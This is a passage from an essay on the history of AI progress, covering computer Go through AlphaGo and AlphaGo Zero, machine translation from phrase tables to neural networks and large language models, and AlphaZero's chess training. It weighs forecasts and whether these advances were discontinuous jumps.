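Professionals also had to reduce the handicaps they gave. The table shows selected wins by programs, mostly from computer-go.info's list of matches.

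| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| July 2010 | MoGoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 7 stones |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones |
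| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 4 stones |

Better software must account for most of the gain up to 2012, because MoGo had run on a supercomputer, while Zen beat Takemiya on four PCs with 22 processor cores in total.

### The plateau after 2012

The handicap then stayed at four stones for three years. Cho gave Crazy Stone only three stones in March 2015 and won. That November, the Chinese professional Lian Xiao won two of three games against DolBaram at handicaps of four to six stones.

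The KGS ranks levelled off too. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (March 2012), one player recalled that many people had expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall. He added that taking even two years to gain the next rank would be a major slowdown. At the start of 2016, the established programs still had a stable rank of about 5 dan.

A third record comes from CGOS, a server that rates programs by having them play each other. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, finds slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump on the full-sized board when deep learning arrived in 2016. But CGOS was out of service from 2012 to 2015, so the graph cannot show how much of the rise came in a single year.

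### Forecasts from four years to a hundred

Forecasts for Go varied even more than those for chess. After Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times quoted a prediction that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue, thought in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level within ten years. One did, but it didn't use the deep chess-style search he expected.

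In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, computer scientist Robert Hearn based his estimate on computing power. He calculated that doubling MoGo's power gave it a 63% win rate against the original version, which is worth about half a stone. Gaining one stone therefore takes four times the power, or about four years at the usual pace of hardware improvement. MoGo was then about eight stones weaker than Kim, so it would need 32 years to catch up, until 2040. Hearn warned that this ignored better algorithms, but thought they would shorten the wait by perhaps a decade. Programs actually gained about five stones in less than four years.

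*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, collects several later forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. In May 2014 Coulom told *Wired* that a machine might win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", but added that he didn't like making predictions. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, predicted that it would take at most five years.

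Extending a straight line gave a good forecast again, as it had in chess, but this time it needed some luck. The trend failed soon after Yamashita extended it, and a method that was not in his data made up the lost ground. Coulom's longer estimate was reasonable, since he had seen that the record had not improved for two years. Brundage also reports that about a year before AlphaGo, specialists in game AI generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

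### Networks that predict expert moves

Programmers had long known that poor move selection was holding Go programs back. The programs' search methods relied on quick estimates of which moves were worth considering, and even the strongest programs picked the same move as an expert only 35 to 39% of the time. Researchers had tried using neural networks to select moves since the 1990s, but the networks were small and played badly.

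In December 2014 two groups independently published much better results with deep convolutional networks, the type that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Both groups treated the board as a 19-by-19 image and trained their networks to predict the next move in games between strong players.

Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained an eight-layer network for four days on a single graphics chip. It predicted 41% of moves in professional games and 44% in games from KGS. To test its playing strength, they had it play its top-ranked move each turn, without search. It won 85 to 91% of games against GNU Go, a well-known program that did not use Monte Carlo search, and 12 to 14% against Fuego, a strong program that used it. They estimated the network's strength at 4 to 5 kyu. They wrote that larger networks would probably do better and that a network combined with tree search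 had strong potential to surpass existing programs.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had a larger network that predicted 55% of moves. One of the team, an amateur 6 dan, managed 52% on a sample of the same positions, with a margin of several points. Their experiments also showed how strongly playing strength depended on the size of the network:

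| Network | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 62% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters each | 51.2% | 84% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters each | 54.5% | 95% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters each | 55.2% | 97% |

The expert's move was among the 12-layer network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time, so a search could safely ignore most of the 250 or so legal moves. With tree search added, the network won 87% of games against the network alone. The network hadn't begun to memorise its training games, which the team took as a sign that it could improve further. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo.

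Facebook's program darkforest followed in 2015. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one. This improved its accuracy on the next move only slightly, to about 57%, but it won far more games. Their best network, without any search, won 73% of games against the search program Pachi running 100,000 playouts a move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11%, so the gain was about 530 Elo points in roughly a year.

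On KGS, Tian and Zhu's network held a stable rank of 3 dan without search. It played well across the whole board but sometimes lost large groups through simple local mistakes. Adding tree search partly corrected this and raised it to 5 dan, level with Zen and Crazy Stone. In January 2016 it came third in a KGS tournament, and Tian and Zhu say it would have won without a time-management bug in a game it was winning against Zen. The same month, an experimental version of Zen called Zen19X briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks.

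The record curve therefore didn't show how fast neural networks were improving. The best rank barely moved from 2012 to 2015, but players consisting only of a neural network rose six or seven ranks in about a year, from 4 or 5 kyu to 3 dan. Anyone who compared the published results could have seen this.

### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo also combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, but it used both a policy network to identify moves worth exploring and a value network to estimate who was winning.

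Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from the Go server KGS, until it predicted 57% of the human moves. They then made a copy and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy more likely to play the moves it had made in games it won, and less likely to play those from games it lost. The improved copy won over 80% of games against the original.

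The value network rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised them. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and used one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was memorising almost nothing.

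During a game, AlphaGo searches with the same four steps as earlier programs. At each position in the tree it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 40% that the search has tried 39 times gets a bonus proportional to 0.4/40, or 0.01. An untried move with a probability of 5% gets 0.05. The search therefore starts with moves that look natural and gradually tries less obvious ones.

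When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo judges it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate *v*, and a fast playout gives a result *z*, which is +1 or −1. The program combines them:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

With λ at 0.5, the program gives the estimate and the playout result equal weight, so an estimate of 0.2 and a win, scored as 1, give 0.6. The program then updates the averages along the path. The version with equal weights won at least 95% of games against versions that used only the estimate or only the playout result.

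The original imitation network worked better for suggesting moves than the improved copy, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on the single best one.

### The matches

In DeepMind's own tournament, AlphaGo running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Its Elo rating was about 2890, compared with about 3140 for the version that ran on many machines and a little over 1900 for Crazy Stone.

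The larger version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, in October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played with less thinking time. Overall, AlphaGo won eight of the ten games, which suggests that it was about 240 Elo points, or one KGS rank, stronger than Fan.

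Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, was a much harder opponent. Before the match, Scientific American reported that Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, who had both written leading game programs, expected Lee to win. AlphaGo beat Lee 4 games to 1 in March 2016. In May 2017 a newer version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3 games to 0. Grace takes 2017 as the date of superhuman play, so computers took over 30 years to cross the human range in Go, compared with about 49 in chess.

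### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* described AlphaGo as progress that researchers had not expected for another ten years or so, and Silver and colleagues wrote much the same. One way to check this is to extend the KGS trend, assuming that one rank means the same at every strength and that a professional 9 dan equals an amateur 9 dan, as is assumed on computer-go.info. Lee was probably stronger than a typical 9 dan, so the table also gives the date for a program one rank higher. All the lines start from Zen's ranks, with 5 dan as the level of the established programs at the start of 2016.

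| Trend extended | Ranks a year | Reaches 9 dan | Reaches 10 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 | 1.3 | 2015 | Late 2015 |
| 5 dan in 2012, then Grace's rate | 1.0 | 2016 | 2017 |
| 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2016 | 0.6 | 2023 | Late 2024 |

AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, between a year later and eight and a half years earlier than the trend predicted. A trend fitted only to the years from 2012 to 2015 would have been flat, so it would not have predicted a date.

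DeepMind's tournament gives a similar range. AlphaGo on one machine won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it a four-stone handicap. That handicap is worth about three and a half stones, because the weaker player would have had the first move half the time anyway. The 77% win rate adds 0.9 of a rank, so AlphaGo was about 4.4 stones stronger. The larger version won 77% of games against the single-machine version, which brings the lead to 5.3 stones. That is four years of progress at Zen's early rate, about five at one rank a year and about nine at the slowest rate in the table, before subtracting the time since the previous record.

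The claim that AlphaGo came a full decade early therefore looks somewhat exaggerated, although it describes the surprise of people who had got used to the plateau. Someone who had extrapolated the trend in 2012 and ignored the next three years would have expected a program that strong at nearly the time AlphaGo appeared. AI Impacts' rule for measuring jumps leads to the same conclusion, since it doesn't count progress that only makes up for a standstill. But the plateau was real, and a forecaster in 2015 had no good reason to assume that programs would catch up all at once.

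### Brundage's objection

Brundage argues that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs partly reflects how much hardware DeepMind used. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, and the one that played Fan used 1,202 and 176. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Crazy Stone used no graphics chips. Additional hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. The smallest version, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was rated about 2200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and it may not have been better than Zen19X.

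DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, some of them experts in computer Go, while most Go programs were written by one or two programmers or a small university group. The team could also use a large collection of human games. Brundage thinks it makes little sense to compare a small team's program on a small computer with a large team's program on a huge one and call the difference a breakthrough in algorithms. He thinks AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that forecasters should have expected some such gain once a large company put money and staff into the problem. He still considers AlphaGo impressive, but less sudden than it looked.

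The hardware part of this objection is weaker than it first appears. In DeepMind's tests, adding a second graphics chip to the smallest version of AlphaGo raised its rating from about 2200 to about 2700, so that version seems to have had too few chips to run its networks. The eight-chip version won most of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it a four-stone handicap. Darkforest needed 44 graphics chips to reach 5 dan, so a large supply of chips did not by itself produce a program like AlphaGo.

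Even without search, AlphaGo's improved policy network won 85% of games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan on KGS that ran 100,000 playouts a move. Brundage calls this kind of result one of the most interesting in the paper, but he overstates it when he writes that AlphaGo beat all existing programs even without tree search. Silver and colleagues reported beating all existing programs with a version that ran no playouts but still used both networks to search the tree.

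Other programs soon improved too, which DeepMind's budget doesn't easily explain. In March 2016 Zen beat the professional 9 dan Koichi Kobayashi with a handicap of three stones, one fewer than the previous best. By July it had beaten another 9 dan with two stones. In November it played Cho without a handicap and lost 2 games to 1, running on a single server with four graphics chips. Zen's programmers could learn from AlphaGo's published methods and had more sponsorship than before, but they had far fewer graphics chips than AlphaGo's 280. Lee (2016), in a review of contests between people and programs, had still described a "massive barrier" to matching AlphaGo.

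Brundage's point about people and money is harder to dismiss. Nobody knows how soon a small team would have combined the same components, and the results published in 2014 and 2015 suggest that several groups were working in the same direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, instead stresses that AlphaGo broke the trend with very little that was new. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later argued over this reading.

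### AlphaGo Zero

Brundage had written that training a program entirely through self-play would be more impressive, because it would show that AlphaGo's strength did not depend on human games. DeepMind (2017) announced such a program, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It began training with random moves and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

AlphaGo Zero has one network instead of two to estimate both the move probabilities and the winner, and it uses no playouts. During training, the program runs a tree search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would choose, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, as well as the winner of the game. The improved network makes later searches stronger, which gives it better examples to learn from.

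During games, the new program ran on four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. On DeepMind's Elo scale, the highest rating rose from about 3100 for the program that beat Fan to about 5200 for AlphaGo Zero, or roughly 1,000 points a year. These ratings come largely from games between related programs, which may exaggerate the gaps, but even half that rate would be several times as fast as Go programs had improved in their best years before 2012. DeepMind soon used the same training method for chess.

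## Machine translation from phrase tables to language models

Whether machine translation jumped depends on the measure used, more than in any of the other four fields. Neural networks overtook the older statistical systems between 2014 and 2016. The first neural systems had BLEU scores close to those of the systems they replaced, but human ratings in 2016 showed that Google's new networks had closed more than half of the gap between its old translations and a person's. The record before 2014 is also hard to interpret, because the best published scores declined in some years when the systems were improving.

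### Phrase-based translation

For about ten years before 2014, most leading systems were phrase-based. They learned from parallel text, documents that exist in two languages, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. A program first estimated which words in each pair of sentences corresponded. It then collected short runs of words that had a consistent counterpart in the other language, and counted how often each pair occurred. If the German "auf der Bank" lined up with "on the bench" 70 times and with "at the bank" 30 times, the phrase table listed both translations, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

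The second component was a language model like those in speech recognisers. To translate a sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up their translations and searched for the combination and order with the highest overall score. Suppose the phrase table gives "bench" a score of 0.7 and "bank" 0.3, but under the language model "he has money at the bank" is ten times as likely as "he has money on the bench". Multiplying the scores puts "bank" ahead by 3 to 0.7. Real systems combined a dozen or so such scores, and their builders usually tuned the weights to get the highest BLEU on a sample of text.

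These systems chose each phrase mostly independently of the rest of the sentence, and the language model used only the previous few words as context. They therefore had trouble with long-range dependencies, such as those involving German verbs at the end of a clause.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, recall that each doubling of the training data had raised BLEU by a fixed amount, so each further gain of that size needed twice as much text as the one before. Similarly, each doubling of computer speed in chess added a roughly constant number of Elo points.

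### Davis's account of plateaus

The computer scientist Ernest Davis expected vision and language software to plateau below human ability, and he described how he thought this happened in an email that Grace reprints. In his account, an almost trivial program gives a fairly good baseline, and a moderate amount of work improves on it notably. A very large effort, with huge amounts of data and machine learning, then improves the result somewhat more. After that, researchers can only do more of the same, with steadily diminishing returns.

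Davis's example came from job interviews with translation researchers three or four years earlier. One of them had a BLEU score of 0.37, compared with 0.35 for the competition. This didn't impress Davis, but a colleague who specialised in translation told him that a two-point gain (on the 0 to 100 scale) was really hard to get. Davis was quoting the figures from memory and said he wasn't sure of the details.

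In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which Davis says he wrote in May 2012, he reported that going from 60% to 62% accuracy on a plateau took months of work. He accepted that a conceptual breakthrough could transform the field but saw no way to estimate how likely one was. Without one, he thought it very unlikely that more computing power, more data and incremental advances would bring radical change.

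Overcoming Bias' *AI Progress Estimate* reports that in 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, took a more positive view of the same period, agreeing that translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years. Davis also found Google Translate generally good enough to be useful, so the disagreement is about how fast translation improved in the last few years, which a fixed test can measure.

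### Falling scores and improving systems

NIST, the institute that ran the speech tests, also ran a series of translation contests. In the NIST (2008) results, Google had the best Arabic-English score, a BLEU of 0.477. The best score in NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) was 0.413, but it came from a new test, so the drop of about six points is not evidence that Arabic translation had become worse.

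The two scores come from different texts. NIST had foreseen this problem and also kept a hidden "progress test", which teams translated in several contests. They had to delete the files each time so that they couldn't adapt their systems to it. On this test, the Arabic-English system from the research company BBN rose from 0.419 in 2008 to 0.438 in 2009 and 0.495 in 2012, or 1.9 points a year in both periods. The best Chinese-English score among the returning teams rose from 0.306 to 0.323 and then to 0.337, a gain of 1.7 points in the first year but only about 0.5 a year after that. So Davis's description fits Chinese better than Arabic. For Arabic, two points were about one year of normal progress, though they may well have been hard for any one team to gain.

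Small technical choices could move a score just as much. NIST (2009), for example, changed the reference length its program used in BLEU's penalty for short output. Under the newer rule, IBM's 2008 Arabic score would have been about 0.453 instead of 0.472, a loss of a year's progress, while Google's would hardly have changed. The type of text mattered even more. In 2008 Google's Arabic system scored 0.539 on news and 0.394 on web forums. NIST also compared each output with four human translations, which gives higher scores than comparing it with only one, as most other contests did.

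The other main series, WMT, began as a workshop in 2006 and has run contests every year since. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, compared its best systems from 2007 and 2012 in seven translation directions. They paid people online to rate single translations on a 100-point scale, and discarded the ratings of anyone who couldn't reliably tell deliberately damaged sentences from intact ones. To adjust for the difficulty of the tests, they also had one current system translate both years' texts:

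gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 text − current system on 2012 text)

For accuracy of meaning, the first part of the gain was 2.0 points and the second was 8.3, for a total of 10.3 points, or about two a year. The gain in fluency was almost the same. Average BLEU rose by only 2.1 points over the five years, but by 13.5 after the adjustment.

Most of the measured progress therefore comes from the adjustment, which may be too large. The 2007 texts had been public for years, and the current system may have been trained on some of them. Its BLEU for Czech-English was 52.3 on the 2007 text and 25.0 on the 2012 text, a suspiciously wide gap. The gains also varied a lot by language. Czech-English improved by more than 20 points, while English-German improved by 3 in accuracy and not at all in fluency. Overall, though, both fixed-test comparisons show slow progress rather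 than a plateau.

### Encoders, decoders and attention

In 2014 researchers at Google and the University of Montreal published systems in which a single neural network did the whole translation. The network has two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time. It represents each word as a list of numbers and updates a second list, its state, after every word. The decoder starts from the final state and writes the translation, also one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence *x* and the words it has already written:

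P(translation | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Unlike the old language models, this network can in principle use the entire source sentence and all the words it has already produced. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the human translations in the parallel text.

The weak point was the final state, a fixed-length list of numbers that had to hold a sentence of any length. The Montreal group (Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio) solved this with attention. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before writing each new word, the decoder gives every source word a relevance score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the lists. The usual conversion raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so three source words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights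 of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then draws mostly on the first source word, and the weights can change for the next word it writes.

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper from a Google team, introduced the transformer. In each layer, attention combines information about each word with information from all the other words in the sentence. Because the transformer doesn't read words one at a time, graphics chips can process a whole training sentence at once, which makes it practical to train larger networks on more text.

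### From the baseline to the record

The first neural translation systems roughly matched the older phrase-based method. On the English-French task of WMT 2014, five networks combined by Ilya Sutskever and his colleagues at Google scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best entry in the contest. The 2011 speech result had likewise beaten a standard version of the old method but not the best one. Bahdanau's network scored 28.5 on all sentences, below the standard system's 33.3, because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without rare words, it scored 36.2 to the standard system's 35.6.

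By 2016 neural translation was clearly ahead of phrase-based translation. At that year's WMT evaluation, the University of Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight translation directions, and in seven of them human judges ranked its system first or tied for first among those trained only on the supplied data. Edinburgh's team had found a way to handle rare words by splitting them into common pieces, and it had created extra training data by machine-translating target-language text back into the source language.

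Rico Sennrich, who led this work, also compared Edinburgh's systems from several years on one English-German test. The best conventional system gained a little under two points from 2013 to 2016, and the 2016 neural system was more than two and a half points ahead of it. At that rate, conventional systems would have needed about four years to gain as much. But a neural system from Montreal had already done well in English-German in 2015, so the lead built up over at least two contests and the advance in any single year was smaller.

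The English-German test of WMT 2014 shows what happened next. The last score comes from NLP-progress' *Machine translation*, a public list of records.

| Year | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Phrase-based | 20.7 |
| 2016 | Google, one network with attention | 24.6 |
| 2016 | Google, several networks combined | 26.3 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 |
| 2018 | Transformer with back-translated text | 35.0 |

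The record BLEU score rose by 14 points in four years, about 3.6 a year, several times as fast as Edinburgh's conventional systems had improved. Part of the last gain came from data, because the 2018 system was also trained on more than 200 million additional German sentences. Still, by BLEU, the shift in translation was mainly a change in the rate of improvement, as it had been in speech recognition.

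### Google's 2016 system and its raters

More of the improvement came in a single step when measured by human ratings. In September 2016 Google announced that it was replacing the phrase-based system behind Google Translate with neural networks. Its researchers asked bilingual raters to score the old system, the new one and human translators from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the averages were 4.89, 5.43 and 5.50, so the new system closed 87% of the gap between the old system and the humans. Across six translation directions, the share ranged from 58% to 87%. Newspapers sometimes misreported these shares of the gap as translations being "60% better".

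On a common test, English-French from WMT 2014, the best phrase-based system scored 37.0 BLEU and Google's neural networks scored 40.35. Human raters gave the phrase-based system 3.87, the networks 4.46 and human translations 4.82. The networks therefore closed about 60% of the gap with human translations while gaining just over three BLEU points. Google then trained the networks further to raise their BLEU directly. The score rose to 41.16, but the human rating, at 4.44, didn't improve.

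BLEU probably undervalued the neural systems, because phrase-based ones assembled their output from the short runs of words that it counts, and their builders had tuned them for it. A sentence could score well for correct fragments and still be awkward to read as a whole. BLEU is even less useful for comparing machines with people. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports BLEU scores of 40.06 for a neural system and 35.76 for a human translator on a Chinese-English test from 2003, though few people would have preferred the machine's translation.

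In human ratings, Google's gains in the six translation directions were between 0.30 and 0.57 points, or 5 to 9.5% of the full scale. Graham and colleagues had measured gains of about 2% of their scale a year, so Google's gains would equal roughly two and a half to five years of earlier progress. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two groups used different raters, languages and questions. It suggests a noticeable jump, but one equal to well under ten years of progress.

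### Learning curves that cross

Koehn and Knowles compared how the two methods improved with more data. They trained both kinds of system on 386 million words of English with Spanish translations, and on half of that text, a quarter and so on, down to 1/1024.

| English words of training text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | – |
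| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | – |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

With the least training data, the neural system was useless. It turned the start of a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination. It overtook the basic phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data. With all the data, it also beat a phrase-based version whose language model was trained on two billion additional words of Spanish.

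Someone who had tested both systems on small samples could have predicted roughly where their scores would cross. Over the first six doublings of the training data, the neural system gained about 4.0 points per doubling and the phrase-based one 1.4, so the gap was closing quickly. The neural system's lead after the crossing was much harder to predict. At 4.0 points per doubling, it would have reached almost 42 with the full data, but its gains shrank and it reached 31.1.

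In practice, nobody had the two curves in time. Koehn and Knowles published theirs in 2017, using a network that already had attention and a way of splitting rare words. The networks of 2014 would have needed more data to catch up with phrase-based systems. The crossing point also kept moving. In 2019 Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that a carefully tuned neural system could beat a phrase-based one with far less text than Koehn and Knowles had found necessary. For English-French, researchers had had hundreds of millions of words since before 2014. Translation between the big languages improved because a new method made better use of data people already had, not because the data reached a critical size. A forecaster would have had to notice how steeply neural systems were improving, since the record of phrase-based systems gave no sign of the coming improvement.

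The new method was also worse in some ways that average scores don't show. When Koehn and Knowles trained both systems on medical text and tested them on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 BLEU and the phrase-based one 10.2. A network trained on software manuals translated the German for "look around you" as "Switches to paused". Phrase-based systems tended to leave unfamiliar words untranslated, which at least alerted the reader to a problem, while neural ones wrote fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. One translation said police had "stabbed" a man when they had closed in on him. The neural system also did worse on sentences of more than about 60 word pieces, often because it ended the translation too early.

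### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had matched human translators on Chinese-English news. Hany Hassan and his colleagues defined parity with humans as no statistically significant difference between ratings of machine and human translations on a given test. Their test used about 2,000 sentences from WMT 2017. Bilingual raters scored each sentence's translation on its own, and Microsoft's best systems scored about as well as professional translations the company had commissioned.

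Two groups challenged the claim within months. Samuel Läubli, Sennrich and Martin Volk suspected that judging sentences one at a time hides a machine's mistakes. If a translated article calls the same company by two names, or a pronoun changes gender halfway through, each sentence may look fine by itself. They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with the human translations, first sentence by sentence and then as whole articles. For accuracy, the translators had no significant preference between isolated sentences, but with whole articles they chose the human version about half the time and the machine's a little over a third of the time. For fluency, they preferred the human version in both comparisons.

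Antonio Toral and his colleagues objected to the test. Half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the language it came from. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a larger difference between the two than non-professional raters did.

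Microsoft's result was correct under its own definition, but that definition depends on how closely the raters examine the translations. When raters see only one sentence at a time, finding no difference is weak evidence that human and machine translations are equally good. Microsoft's 2016 speech recognition result had the same problem.

### Large language models and harder tests

The latest change of method came from large language models, transformers that learn from enormous amounts of general text and can translate on request. The subtitles of WMT's annual findings show roughly when this happened. In 2023 the subtitle was "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

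By then the contest's texts had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that human raters in 2024 almost always gave the best system in each language 90 to 100 points out of 100, and that the top systems made hardly any mistakes translating from English to Spanish. So the organisers picked harder texts the next year. The 2025 contest had 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and human evaluation covered about half of the pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). The systems received whole documents, which answers one of the objections of 2018, and professional annotators marked the errors.

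Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro won most often, placing in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, according to Lingohub, a translation software company. Dranch (2025) reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that the dedicated neural engines, including Google Translate and DeepL, scored below large language models on every task. Dedicated neural systems, which had replaced phrase tables nine years earlier, had now lost their lead as well. It is hard to tell how many years of progress separate them from the language models, because the texts changed at the same time.

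Automatic scores can still give a misleading picture of which system is best. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking could favour systems that generate many translations and pick the best one using a metric similar to those behind the ranking. A system from the Chinese company Tencent came first in nearly every language pair in that ranking, but Gemini had the most wins in the human evaluation that followed.

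The 2026 tests are harder again. For *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere had people mark the errors one system made on the 2024 and 2026 texts, much as Graham and colleagues had done for 2007 and 2012. For widely spoken languages, the 2024 texts were nearly solved and the 2026 texts were much more difficult. The annotators were not quite the same, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Cohere also found that when real errors are rare, a popular automatic metric's scores mostly reflect its bias toward certain words.

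Entrants now use more computing power on each translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt language models to write several versions of each passage, refining the earlier ones. The models then compare the versions in pairs, and the version with the most votes is chosen. On the 2025 texts, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each version separately.

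Human translators also take part. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents an automatic judge and its early ranking of the systems in 21 language pairs. People who corrected an existing translation came first or second in every pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3, while people who translated from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, behind GPT-5.5 and other strong general-purpose models. The best systems may now translate better than a professional's first draft, or the judge may be biased toward polished text. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation, in which WMT (2026) planned to have people compare the translations directly and to include every system, whatever its automatic score.

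## Neural networks in chess since 2017

In December 2017 DeepMind applied AlphaGo Zero's training method to chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, beat the leading engine, Stockfish, and less than three years later Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their engine. Both gains were modest on the Elo scale. AlphaZero's lead equalled one to two years of progress at the earlier rate of about 50 points a year, and Stockfish's new network added about two years' worth. After that, the top ratings rose more slowly than before, whereas progress in Go, speech recognition, translation and image classification sped up once neural networks became the main method.

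### How AlphaZero learned chess

Neural networks had a poor record in chess before 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several earlier attempts. One from 1995 won 13% of its games against the program GnuChess. One from 2016 played at the level of a strong grandmaster, but the best engines were by then far stronger than any grandmaster. All of these programs used a network in an ordinary alpha-beta search, and none could compete with engines that used faster, hand-written evaluation functions.

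AlphaZero also replaced the search. Like AlphaGo Zero, it combines Monte Carlo tree search with a single network, which gives each move a probability *p* and the position a value *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. For chess, the value also has to allow for draws, which count as 0. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero can't use rotated or mirrored positions as extra training examples, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board.

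The self-play training is otherwise much like AlphaGo Zero's, with 800 simulations before each move. Every position provides two training targets: π, the share of simulations that the search spent on each move, and *z*, the final result of the game. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probability for each move matches the share of simulations the search gave it. If the network gave a move 40% and the search gave it 75%, training raises the 40%. The third term discourages very large weights.

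AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It trained for nine hours in total and played 44 million games. Training was this fast because AlphaZero played the games in parallel on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. The first four hours of training would have taken more than two years on one chip.

Silver and colleagues suggest that using Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta search helped, because a network occasionally misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search looks for the single best line, so one position wrongly scored as winning can determine the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores, so an error of 0.8 in one of 1,000 positions changes the average by only 0.0008.

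### The matches against Stockfish

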